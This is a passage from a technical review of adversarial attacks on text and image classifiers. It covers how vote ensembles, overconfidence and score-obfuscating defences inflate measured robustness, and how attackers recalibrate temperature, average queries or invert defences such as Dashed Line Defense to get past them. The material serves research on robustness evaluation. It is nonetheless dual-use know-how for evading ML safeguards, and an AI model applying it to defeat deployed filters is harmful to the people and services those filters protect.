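On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, training on adversarial examples scored 14.2% under TextFooler. RanMASK, a more complex defence, did worse than that with logits and better with votes. With the same switch to votes, RanMASK also went from worse than adversarial training to better on AG News under BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug.

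The exception is IMDB, where logits did better than votes by 5.5 points under TextFooler and 5 points under BERT-Attack. The caption above the paper's results nevertheless lists votes as best under all three attacks, and the paper doesn't explain the exception. Every accuracy reported for IMDB is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests that the test used 200 reviews instead of the 1,000 planned for each dataset. With 200 reviews, differences of this size could be due to chance.

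Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, found large gains from voting with a different defence, which adds random noise inside the network and masks the words the output is most sensitive to. They averaged logits in their main tests because voting would hide the confidence changes that TextFooler and PWWS rely on, and so give "a false impression" of robustness.

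In a separate test, they counted votes instead of averaging scores. Robust accuracy under TextFooler rose by 8.5 to 22.4 points across all six combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on AG News, it rose from 63.2% to 85.4%. They present voting as a practical defence against attackers who need scores, but they, too, tested it only against score-based attacks.

Moon and colleagues also found that light random masking can disrupt an attack without any voting. They tested a model that masks a few random words and averages its predictions over several masked copies of the text. With one masked word, the attack success rate rose from 86.7% with a single copy to 100% with 50. With five masked words, it rose from 68.4% to 96.3%. Using more copies weakened the defence because averaging removed the random noise that had been disrupting the attack's search. They conclude that most of the model's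 apparent robustness came from obscuring that search.

### Do sharp votes force attackers to use labels?

Zeng and colleagues had already claimed that sharp votes force attackers to use decision-based attacks in their 2021 preprint, which has the same AG News results and entropies. Both versions cite Maheshwary and colleagues' genetic attack as an example of such an attack, but neither tests it or any other decision-based attack.

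The results show that three greedy attacks do much worse when the defence counts votes, but not that every score-based attack would fail or that a label-only attack would succeed. An attacker could also keep using scores but change several words at once. Zeng and colleagues expect this to weaken SAFER's vote ensemble, but they don't report an experiment.

The earlier example of 100 copies with logit gaps from 1 to 6 shows why this could work. One edit that lowered every gap by 0.9 changed no votes. Suppose the gaps are evenly spread and a second edit has the same effect. If the effects add up, the two edits together lower every gap by 1.8. About 16 copies then switch to "negative", so the score falls to 0.84 and now responds to further edits.

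Choosing which words to combine is difficult. A 43-word text has 43 single words to test but 903 pairs, and if the output is very sharp, it might take three or four changes to flip any vote. But an attacker doesn't have to try every combination. BinarySelect already removes half the text at a time when it looks for important words, and a change that large is much more likely to split the vote. It could also help to start from random substitutions, as most decision-based attacks do. The copies disagree near the decision boundary, so even a vote ensemble gives useful scores there.

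"Forces" is therefore too strong. Sharp votes make single-word greedy search a poor choice, and label-only attacks are one of several alternatives.

Zeng and colleagues advise using votes in a deployed system and logits when testing whether a defence works. Deploying votes makes sense if real attackers mostly run standard attack software, since votes take no more computation than logits and clean accuracy on AG News was similar with both. Testing with logits removes one source of misleading results, but it tests a different classifier from the one in use. The logit ensemble can label a text differently, and RanMASK's certificate doesn't apply to it. A developer who plans to deploy votes therefore also needs to test the defence with an attack that works on votes.

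### Later defences that use random copies

More recent work on these defences has focused on certificates. A certificate doesn't depend on how well an attack searches, so sharp votes can't inflate it by misleading the attacker.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words instead of masking them and takes a majority vote on the resulting copies. Because the copies differ in length, the certificate can cover inserted and deleted words as well as substitutions. Earlier methods deleted the same share of words from every text, but long texts can usually lose more without becoming unclassifiable, so AdaptDel adjusts the share to the text's length. On four language tasks, the researchers report that the median certificate covered up to 30 orders of magnitude more altered texts than earlier certificates did, with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

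Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, apply voting to large language models. They argue that masking words damages a sentence's grammar and meaning, so they fill the masked positions with synonyms. Their method uses a language model to pick out the most informative words of the text, then makes copies of this shortened text, groups them by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group. Discarding the copies outside that group is meant to make the vote more lopsided, which allows a larger certificate. They report better certified bounds and less computation than earlier methods.

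Synonyms complicate the proof, however, because a synonym depends on the word it replaces, while a mask is the same whatever word it hides. If the attacker changes a word, its synonyms may change too, so a copy of the attacked text can differ from the original's copies even where the changed word has been replaced. CluCERT's certificate uses a bound like RanMASK's, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 for how stable the filled-in words are. This factor can only make the bound tighter, so it doesn't seem to allow for the extra difference that synonyms introduce.

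In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply random masking to search engines, where the attacker wants to push a document up the rankings. Their system averages relevance scores over the masked copies. With 90% masking, the success rate of keyword stuffing (adding the search terms to a document) fell from 92.9% to 11.9% for a BERT-based ranker. They tested four attacks designed for rankings but didn't compare averaging with voting.

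## What happens when a model is overconfident?

An overconfident classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class, even though its accuracy is lower than its confidence. Raina and colleagues found that making a text classifier more confident can triple its robust accuracy without changing any of its labels. An attacker who can read the logits can undo this gain by raising the temperature, which returns robust accuracy to its original level.

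### Earlier cases in image classifiers

Image researchers had already seen this with defensive distillation, which trains a network at a high temperature and runs it at a temperature of 1. In tests on handwritten digits with a training temperature of 100, the distilled network's logits were about 80 times as large as an ordinary network's, and a standard attack succeeded only 0.45% of the time. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), two of the method's inventors, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also stopped a second common attack.

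That same month, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke the defence by correcting for the training temperature. Their attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network and 86% against an ordinary one. Their three stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* later succeeded every time on both kinds of network.

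The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classes distillation as gradient masking, which deprives attacks of useful gradients but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. Some included a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

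Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient masking, such as a random search finding adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can show none of them and still mask its gradients.

Overconfidence can cause gradient masking even when nobody intended a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-reading networks whose scores were often exactly 1 and 0. Rounding then left a white-box attack with zero gradients until the researchers changed the function it tries to maximise. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, the field still has no single procedure that handles masking in every kind of system.

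### Lowering the temperature of a text classifier

Raina and colleagues first took classifiers trained in the usual way and lowered only their temperature at inference. The classifiers used DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT, which are encoder models: they turn text into vectors for a classifier instead of generating new text. The datasets were Rotten Tomatoes, AG News and tweets labelled with one of six emotions. The four attacks used TextAttack's implementations and default settings.

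Each cell below gives DeBERTa's robust accuracy at the normal temperature, then at the low one.

| Dataset (classes) | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (2) | 31.4%, 37.7% | 17.8%, 54.4% | 20.4%, 59.3% | 20.1%, 65.6% |
| AG News (4) | 78.5%, 85.7% | 31.6%, 84.8% | 42.3%, 88.2% | 46.2%, 88.2% |
| Twitter emotions (6) | 30.2%, 30.6% | 5.8%, 16.6% | 11.8%, 28.9% | 8.3%, 31.0% |

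The ordinary and overconfident classifiers give every text the same label, so any example that fools one also fools the other. TextFooler's examples against the ordinary classifier on Rotten Tomatoes therefore prove that the true robust accuracy of both is at most 17.8%. The overconfident classifier's measured robust accuracy was 54.4%, and at least 36.5 points of that are an "illusion of robustness", a term Raina and colleagues introduced for this effect. Overconfidence had a similar effect on the other encoders, raising measured robust accuracy under TextFooler from 17.0% to 53.6% for RoBERTa and from 21.0% to 45.8% for BERT.

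The effect varies a lot between datasets. Against the overconfident classifiers, TextFooler succeeded on about one in ten of the AG News items that they had labelled correctly, but on more than four in five of the tweets. Raina and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a single emotional word can decide the label of a short tweet, so one substitution can change it even when the scores don't help the attack.

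The same reasoning may explain why BAE's success rate on Rotten Tomatoes fell only from 65% to 58%. BAE was the weakest of the four attacks on the ordinary classifier but the strongest on the overconfident one. Its BERT-based substitutes can differ more in meaning from the original word than synonyms do, so a single substitution may often change the label without using the scores.

Very high temperatures also gave mixed results. Under TextFooler, they raised robust accuracy from 31.6% to 59.2% on AG News, but by only three points on Rotten Tomatoes and one point on the tweets.

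### Overconfidence by accident

Developers can create the same illusion without changing the temperature. Raina and colleagues noticed this while testing DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. DDi-AT came from research on images. Their adaptation for text alters the word vectors of each training text to make three adversarial versions, then looks for a network update that reduces the error on all three.

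DDi-AT appeared to work very well, raising robust accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes under TextFooler from 17.8% to 56.5%, but the classifier's average confidence was 99.97%. The researchers traced this confidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to the same length before every update. When they removed that step, average confidence dropped to 97.0%, about the same as for ordinary training.

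Adding gradient normalisation to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised average confidence to 99.96% and robust accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%. Most of DDi-AT's apparent advantage therefore didn't depend on adversarial training.

Raina and colleagues don't say why normalisation has this effect, but one plausible explanation is that it amplifies small gradients. A batch of texts that the classifier already labels correctly and confidently produces a small gradient, so it normally has little influence on training. Normalisation gives it as much influence as a batch full of mistakes, so training keeps pushing the logits further apart. Gradient clipping, a more common technique that only shortens gradients above a set length, left average confidence at about 97%.

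Normalisation had a similar effect on other kinds of adversarial training. Training with PGD, a widely used method, gave a robust accuracy of 19.9% under TextFooler without normalisation and 58.0% with it. Clean accuracy was between 88% and 89% in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference in robustness.

### Recalibrating before the attack

An attacker can respond by choosing a better temperature for the attack. The simpler of the two methods that Raina and colleagues tested is a standard way to calibrate a classifier, which means making its confidence match its accuracy:

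1. The attacker collects the classifier's logits for a set of ordinary texts with known labels.
2. They find the temperature $T_a$ that makes the correct labels most probable:

$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log P(c_i^* \mid x_i; T)$$

3. They divide the logits by $T_a$, compute new scores from them, and run the attack on those scores.
4. They send the resulting texts to the original classifier.

Here $c_i^*$ is the correct label of text $x_i$. The sum penalises confident mistakes heavily, so an overconfident classifier gets a temperature above 1. For the low-temperature classifier on Rotten Tomatoes, recalibration lowered average confidence from 99.98% to 90.4%, close to the classifier's accuracy of 89.0%.

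The next table gives robust accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes before and after recalibration.

| DeBERTa classifier | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 37.7%, 31.4% | 54.4%, 17.8% | 59.3%, 20.5% | 65.6%, 21.6% |
| Gradient normalisation | 33.7%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 18.8% | 53.0%, 21.4% | 59.1%, 21.1% |
| DDi-AT | 39.2%, 31.8% | 56.5%, 18.4% | 61.1%, 23.1% | 66.7%, 22.9% |
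| PGD with normalisation | 39.9%, 33.7% | 58.0%, 17.7% | 64.5%, 25.2% | 67.0%, 25.7% |

Recalibration removed nearly all the gains. For the low-temperature classifier, TextFooler's result returned to the ordinary classifier's 17.8%, as expected with two classes once rounding no longer creates ties. Recalibration hardly affected the less overconfident classifiers. PGD without normalisation stayed at 19.9%, so its small gain over ordinary training wasn't an effect of overconfidence.

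Recalibration can also change which version of a defence looks most robust. DDi-AT searches for its adversarial examples in several steps. Before recalibration, its robust accuracy under PWWS was 61.1% with three steps and 40.1% with seven. After recalibration, it was 23.1% with three steps and 31.2% with seven.

### Searching for the attacker's best temperature

Calibration makes the scores more accurate, but the attacker wants the temperature at which the attack works best. The second method therefore runs an attack on labelled texts at different temperatures and picks the temperature that gives the lowest robust accuracy. Robust accuracy tends to be high at very low and very high temperatures and low in between, so a standard minimum-finding search needs only a few trials. Raina and colleagues chose the temperature using DeepWordBug, and the same temperature also worked for the other attacks.

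For overconfident classifiers, the search did no better than calibration. Under TextFooler, both brought the low-temperature classifier's robust accuracy back to 17.8%. The search was more useful for the underconfident classifier, whose scores were all close to one half. Its robust accuracy under TextFooler was 21.0% at first, 21.9% after calibration and 17.8% after the search. Calibration failed because it left average confidence at 50.00004%.

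The type of calibration also matters. Raina and colleagues tried a version of Platt scaling, which adjusts each class separately instead of dividing all the logits by one number. With this adjustment, the low-temperature classifier's robust accuracy under TextFooler averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points between training runs. Unlike a change of temperature, separate adjustments can change the order of the classes, so the attack may find texts that fool only the adjusted classifier.

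### What access the attacker needs

Both methods need either the logits or unrounded probabilities. Developers can get these from their own classifiers. Raina and colleagues recommend recalibrating the classifier in every robustness test.

An outsider also has to avoid attracting attention. Calibration needs only ordinary texts, which look harmless to a provider. Searching for the best temperature means repeating an attack many times, and the provider may notice and block so many similar queries. With either method, the outsider still has to make the queries for the final attack.

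If the service rounds its scores to 1 and 0, the attacker could use a decision-based attack, which temperature doesn't affect. Raina and colleagues didn't test one, and they report recalibration only for Rotten Tomatoes in these experiments. On AG News, DDi-AT reached 88.1% under TextFooler, but without a recalibrated result it isn't clear how much of that was real robustness.

### Adversarial examples from another model

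An attacker can also craft texts against an ordinary classifier and send them to the overconfident one, but separately trained classifiers make different mistakes, so texts that fool the first may not fool the second.

Raina and colleagues tested this by attacking an ordinary DeBERTa model and running the resulting adversarial examples on DDi-AT. TextFooler's examples reduced DDi-AT's robust accuracy to 52.5%, compared with 56.5% for a direct attack and 18.4% for a direct attack after recalibration. DeepWordBug's examples had a larger advantage, reducing it to 48.5%, compared with 66.7% for a direct attack. BAE's were less effective than a direct attack, reducing it to 48.9% rather than 39.2%.

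These attacks stop as soon as they change the ordinary classifier's label, so many of the texts they produce are probably just past its decision boundary. A small difference between the two classifiers could then restore the correct label. Carlini and Wagner had broken defensive distillation by transferring examples that the first network misclassified with high confidence. A similar approach might work better on text, but Raina and colleagues didn't try it.

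### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also found that temperature can make a classifier more robust even after recalibration. The temperature must be raised during training, which changes the network's weights and can therefore change the labels it predicts.

At a training temperature of 200, a logit gap of 4.0 gives a confidence of only 50.5%. The network has to widen the gap to 800 to reach 98.2%, the confidence that a gap of 4.0 would give at a temperature of 1. Training therefore pushes the logits much further apart, which makes the output extremely sharp at a temperature of 1, as with defensive distillation.

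Most of the apparent gain in robustness is again illusory. On Rotten Tomatoes, a DeBERTa classifier trained at a temperature of 200 had a robust accuracy of 56.6% under TextFooler. Recalibration reduced that to 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for a classifier trained at a temperature of 1 and recalibrated in the same way. About 8 of the 38 points gained therefore remained. After recalibration, the gains under the other attacks were 3 points for BAE, 10 for PWWS and 14 for DeepWordBug. Clean accuracy fell by one point. All these experiments used gradient normalisation, which limited the loss of clean accuracy at high temperatures.

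Larger logit gaps don't fully explain the improvement. Raina and colleagues suggest that an attack has to change the logits more to cross a wider gap. But if training made every logit 200 times larger, each edit would also change the logits 200 times as much, and the classifier would label every text, edited or not, as it did before. The classifier becomes more robust only if edits move the logits less relative to the gap.

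Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) offer a possible reason from their work on images in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*. They analyze training gradients and show that a low temperature concentrates learning on misclassified examples, while a high temperature spreads it more evenly. Nobody has shown that this effect makes text classifiers more robust, and Raina and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

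The benefit also depends on the dataset. The table shows DeBERTa's robust accuracy under TextFooler after recalibration. In CoLA, the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Dataset | Trained at 1 | Trained at 20 (10 for CoLA and MRPC) | Trained at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 18.8% | 23.1% | 24.8% |
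| Twitter emotions | 6.5% | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| CoLA | 5.4% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| QNLI | 20.7% | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| MRPC | 38.8% | 43.9% | 35.6% |
| AG News, full training set | 29.5% | 23.5% | not tested |
| AG News, 10,000 training texts | 32.3% | 38.3% | 30.3% |

On the full AG News training set, a higher temperature made the classifier less robust. With about a tenth of the data, a temperature of 20 made it more robust, but 100 did not. Results on MRPC varied by several points between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A developer would have to tune the temperature for each dataset, but the best temperature for a given dataset was similar across all four attacks, so testing with one may be enough.

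High-temperature training also improved four kinds of adversarial training on Rotten Tomatoes by 5 to 12 points under TextFooler. For three of the four, though, the starting figures exactly match those of classifiers trained without gradient normalisation. Separately trained classifiers would almost never agree that closely, so these comparisons may not isolate the effect of temperature.

### Later tests of high-temperature training

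A larger benchmark has since reported much bigger gains. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) trained DeBERTa at a temperature of 10 on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Robust accuracy under TextFooler rose from 9.9% to 47.8%, while the best of three adversarial training methods reached 10.6%. They concluded that high-temperature training consistently outperformed the older defences.

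Wang and Lin don't describe any recalibration before the attacks. When Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa at the same temperature on the same dataset and then recalibrated it, robust accuracy rose only from 18.8% to 23.2%. Most of the 38-point gain in the benchmark could therefore disappear after recalibration. Wang and Lin's tests can't rule this out because they used only TextFooler and TextBugger, which both rely on scores.

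They also propose a variant that adjusts the training temperature for each text:

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the classifier's scores. For two classes, entropy measured with natural logarithms is at most 0.69, so the temperature always stays between 10 and 10.35. The variant beat the fixed temperature by 1.6 points on these reviews, but such a small change in temperature seems unlikely to be the reason.

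Both studies tested attacks only on encoder models, not on generative language models such as Llama and Mistral, partly because the generative models were often less accurate on the unaltered texts. Neither study therefore shows whether generative models can produce the same illusion.

Xuan and colleagues found a similarly large gap between attacks on an image classifier. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, at a temperature of 100 and attacked it at a temperature of 1. Its accuracy was 94.3% under one gradient-based attack but 37.3% under another with the same limit on how much each pixel could change. The network's true robust accuracy can't be higher than 37.3%, because the second attack found adversarial examples for the rest of the images. Xuan and colleagues present high-temperature training as a defence against untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong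 label, and acknowledge that it doesn't protect against attacks that aim for a particular class.

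## Do attacks that use only labels get past these defences?

A defence that changes the scores but never the label gives no protection against a decision-based attack. Temperature scaling is the simplest example. Vote ensembles and other randomised defences can change the label too. Only one test described below ran a label-only attack on a randomised text classifier, and the randomness made that attack much less successful.

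### Defences that never change a label

A decision-based attack chooses each query using only the labels it has already received and some random numbers $r$:

$$x_{t+1} = A\big(x_1, F(x_1), \dots, x_t, F(x_t);\ r\big)$$

Suppose a defended classifier gives every text the same label as the original classifier $F$. A label-only attack run on both with the same random numbers sends each the same first query, gets the same label back, sends the same second query, and so on. It ends with the same rewritten text after the same number of queries.

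Lowering a classifier's temperature can raise its robust accuracy under TextFooler, but it would have no effect on a label-only attack such as LBA.

The argument holds only if the two classifiers give the same label to every text the attacker might send. Adversarial training changes the network's weights and therefore some of its labels, so the argument doesn't cover it, and researchers have to measure its effect on label-only attacks.

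### Votes near the decision boundary

A vote ensemble can change labels in two ways. The majority label from the copies may differ from the original classifier's label, and the same text can get different labels on different queries because the defence draws new random copies each time.

Suppose 52% of all possible copies of a rewritten review vote for the wrong class. Judged by all its copies, the review is an adversarial example. If the defence classifies only 25 copies per query, the probability that at least 13 of them vote wrongly is

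$$\sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.52^{k}\, 0.48^{25-k} \approx 0.58$$

The attacker therefore sees the wrong label in 58% of queries. The table gives the chance of a wrong label for other texts, with 25 and 101 copies.

| Share of all copies voting wrongly | 25 copies | 101 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7% | below 0.1% |
| 40% | 15% | 2% |
| 48% | 42% | 34% |
| 52% | 58% | 66% |
| 60% | 85% | 98% |
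| 70% | 98% | above 99.9% |

Labels are reliable far from the decision boundary and close to random near it. This makes things harder for decision-based attacks, because most of them start with a misclassified text and restore original words as long as the label stays wrong, which moves the text towards the boundary.

The attack can then count a failed rewrite as a success. If it tries ten rewrites, each misclassified by 48% of copies, the chance that at least one gets the wrong label is over 99%. The attack may keep that rewrite even though most copies classify it correctly.

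Repeating a query helps, but the attacker would need about 100 labels to identify the 52% text as adversarial with 95% reliability. If the service also reports the vote shares, averaging them takes about 70 queries, so scores are still more useful than labels here. The attacker can use fewer queries by stopping the restoration of words earlier, at a text where 70% of copies are misclassified. One query is usually enough to confirm such a text, but the text contains more changed words.

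Researchers also have to decide what counts as a success. A spammer may need the filter to fail only once, and the 52% text has a 58% chance of fooling it on the first attempt. If the test takes the most common label from five queries, the chance of success is 65%. If it considers all possible copies, the text always counts as adversarial. Robust accuracy for a randomised classifier therefore depends on the definition of success as well as on the attack. A valid certificate for the vote ensemble doesn't depend on which attack researchers choose, since it limits label-only attacks too.

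### A test on text: AdvFooler

In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a label-only attack on a randomised text classifier. Their defence, AdvFooler, adds new random noise to the network's hidden layers at every query. It needs no retraining and added only 2.6% to the time BERT took to classify the IMDB test set, whereas SAFER and RanMASK took more than 23 times as long as plain BERT. The developer sets the amount of noise by checking how much clean accuracy falls, and the main experiments allowed a fall of at most one percentage point.

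The noise makes word importance unreliable. If the noise has variance $\nu$ and enters at one hidden layer $h$, the importance an attacker measures is approximately normally distributed around its true value, with variance

$$\nu\left(\lVert \nabla g(h(x)) \rVert^2 + \lVert \nabla g(h(\tilde{x})) \rVert^2\right)$$

where $x$ is the full text, $\tilde{x}$ is the text without the word, and $\nabla g$ measures how strongly the correct class's logit responds to changes in the hidden layer. (The paper prints the norms without squares, but its derivation requires them.) In one news item, "Airlines" was the most important word without noise, and "Yesterday" appeared more important with it.

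AdvFooler raised BERT's robust accuracy under TextFooler from 36.8% to 50.1% on AG News and from 11.9% to 49.1% on IMDB. On IMDB, the average number of queries rose from 439 to 2,759.

For the label-only test, Hoang and colleagues used the kind of attack that Maheshwary and colleagues introduced. They sent each resulting text to the classifier five times and used the most common label.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
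|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.3% | 38.1% |
| AdvFooler, noise scale 0.7 | 78.8% | 15.4% |
| AdvFooler, noise scale 0.9 | 83.3% | 9.5% |
| AdvFooler, noise scale 1.1 | 85.7% | 5.7% |

The paper doesn't name the dataset for this test, but it was probably AG News. The figures for plain BERT imply an accuracy of 94.2% before the attack, which matches the AG News experiments but not the IMDB ones. The same calculation gives 90.9% at the highest noise scale, so that setting lowers clean accuracy by about three points.

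If the dataset was AG News, switching from TextFooler to a label-only attack made the attacker less successful, both with and without the defence. However, the label-only attack seems to have been a weak version. Maheshwary and colleagues reported that their version cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 5.8%, compared with 58.3% in this test. Hoang and colleagues also describe the five-query check only for the label-only test. If TextFooler needed only one wrong label to count as successful, the comparison favours it.

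The attack also accepted every label without rechecking it, so it could stop at a text that only appeared to be adversarial. An attacker who checked promising texts several times would avoid many of these false successes. Hoang and colleagues didn't test such an attacker, or a score-based one who averages repeated measurements of word importance. They acknowledge that these averages should be close to the original importance scores.

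The AdvFooler paper tests SAFER and RanMASK against score-based attacks, but uses a label-only attack only on plain BERT and AdvFooler. Zeng and colleagues didn't run a label-only attack on SAFER or RanMASK either. So neither paper shows whether such an attack would defeat these vote ensembles, whose sharp votes are supposedly the reason it is needed.

### Misleading scores in image classifiers

Researchers have designed defences for image classifiers that deliberately return misleading scores. Most of their tests use the Square attack, a score-based method that changes random square patches of an image and keeps a change if it narrows the gap between the two highest class scores.

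Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, introduced a defence known as AAA, which makes the gap appear to grow as an attack makes progress. It divides the possible gaps into intervals of length $\tau$, usually 6, and in its linear version reflects each gap $m$ about the midpoint $c$ of its interval:

$$m' = c - (m - c) = 2c - m$$

AAA also adjusts the scores so that confidence matches accuracy more closely. A second version, AAA-sine, replaces the reflection with a wave, so the reported gap moves in the wrong direction only some of the time.

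Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, divide the gaps into intervals too, but the reported gap jumps between two lines. Let $u$ be the distance of the true gap from the bottom of its interval. Measured from the same point, the reported gap is

$$h\tau + (1-h)u \quad \text{or} \quad h\tau - hu$$

with $h = 0.3$ in their main tests. Narrow strips within each interval determine which formula applies. On the upper line, a smaller true gap gives a smaller reported gap, but on the lower line it gives a larger one.

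Applied to the review "The acting is superb and the story moves quickly", with $\tau = 6$ and AAA's confidence adjustment left out, the two defences would report these logit gaps:

| Text sent to the classifier | True gap | AAA, linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Without "superb" | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.20 |
| Without "quickly" | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| "grand" replaces "superb" | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.85 |
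| "hastily" also replaces "quickly" | −0.3 | −5.7 | −2.01 |

Deleting "superb" now appears to make the review more positive. TextFooler would rank that word below "quickly" and would reject "grand" as a substitute. But the sign of the gap never changes, so a label-only attack would find the adversarial example in the last row as easily as before.

Both defences work well against the standard Square attack. When the attack used 2,500 queries on CIFAR-10, AAA raised one network's robust accuracy from 0.09% to 80.59%. On the ImageNet photo dataset, Dashed Line Defense raised another network's robust accuracy from 1.6% to 72.3%.

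Random Logit Scaling is a defence that multiplies the logits by random factors. In their main CIFAR-10 test, Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image. Factors between 0.5 and 1,000 reduced the Square attack's success rate from 100% to 43.1%.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses the network's gradients to choose scores that point the attacker in a poor direction, while keeping the top class the same. The total change in the probabilities is meant to be at most 0.5, but it averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the Square attack's success rate with 1,000 queries from 99.4% to 30.7%.

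Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true direction and the one an attacker would infer from their scores. It averaged about 25 to 28 degrees over 100 steps on CIFAR-10, compared with 8 to 10 for AAA. According to their theory, the chance of misjudging a random change, for small steps, is at least the angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 15% at 27 degrees. The attacker could therefore still judge most changes correctly, but the errors add up over a long search.

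### Label-only attacks on these image defences

Chen and colleagues, Dashtbani and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defences don't stop decision-based attacks. Javeri and colleagues limit their defence to score-based attacks, which they consider generally stronger and harder to defend against. Their method also keeps the top class unchanged, so it can't hinder a label-only attack.

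Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared defences that change scores with defences that add randomness. They ran SignFlip, a label-only attack, on two networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy after the attack.

| Defence | ResNet50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7%, 20.5% | 96.3%, 6.4% |
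| AAA | 97.7%, 20.4% | 96.3%, 5.7% |
| Random noise added to the image | 93.5%, 85.5% | 93.4%, 86.0% |
| Random noise added to hidden features | 92.1%, 82.5% | 93.5%, 76.5% |

AAA made almost no difference, as expected from the argument about labels. Random noise was very effective against SignFlip, but it lowered clean accuracy by three to six points.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested RayS, a label-only attack that searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. They report that it was more effective than the score-based attacks, even when the networks had defences. Noisy labels therefore don't stop every label-only attack, and SignFlip may have failed partly because of how it searches.

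### Replies that still use scores

An attacker can also interpret misleading scores differently. AAA-linear is easy to beat this way because it reverses the apparent direction of progress within each interval. Fu and colleagues had the Square attack switch between reducing and increasing the gap whenever it got stuck. The robust accuracy of one AAA-linear network on ImageNet then fell from 79.9% to 17.5%. With AAA-sine, it fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

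The Pendulum attack, by Dashtbani and colleagues, uses the same idea. It changes direction after a fixed number of failed steps, which lets it escape the dips that AAA-sine creates. On CIFAR-10, when allowed ten failures before each change of direction, it had a success rate of 81.4%, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary Square attack. The average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946, so having scores reduced the number of queries much less than it usually does.

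Changing direction didn't work on Dashed Line Defense, which had a robust accuracy of 71.9% under that attack. A search that sometimes accepts changes that seem worse, but does so less often over time, reduced robust accuracy to 60.9%.

An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ and receives precise scores can respond more directly, by undoing the defence completely. The two lines cover different ranges, so the attacker can tell which line a reported gap comes from, although Fu and colleagues argue otherwise. With the settings in the table above, any reported gap between 0 and 1.8 comes from the lower line and any gap between 1.8 and 6 from the upper one. The full review's reported gap of 0.60 must therefore come from a true gap of $(1.8 - 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0$. Without "superb", the reported gap of 3.20 comes from a true gap of $(3.20 - 1.8)/0.7 = 2.0$. The defence's strength therefore depends on keeping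 $\tau$ and $h$ secret. The linear version of AAA has the same weakness, apart from its confidence adjustment.

Their theoretical guarantee is also less useful for text. It assumes that the attacker doesn't know the settings and that each step changes the gap only slightly. For a randomised version of the defence with $\tau = 6$, the standard attack succeeds with probability at most $0.5^{11}$, or about 0.05%, if no step can change the gap by more than 0.5. Replacing "superb" with "grand" changes the gap by 2.5, and steps of that size raise the bound to 50%.

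Attackers facing a randomised defence need to average the results of repeated queries. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attacker who queried each changed image once with one who queried it ten times and averaged the scores. When the defence added noise to the hidden features of ResNet50, averaging lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 37.3% with the same total of 1,000 queries. With 10,000 queries, it fell to 21.1%.

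Averaging works less well against Random Logit Scaling, but an attacker can instead track the ratio between two logit gaps, which doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by the same number. Suppose a news classifier's gaps between "sport" and the other three classes are 5, 5 and 5, and deleting a word changes them to 1.5, 6 and 6. The smallest gap divided by the largest falls from 1 to 0.25, whatever random factor the defence uses. This ratio doesn't detect edits that shrink all the gaps by the same proportion, and it requires scores precise enough to recover the logits. It also requires at least three classes, because a two-class classifier has only one gap.

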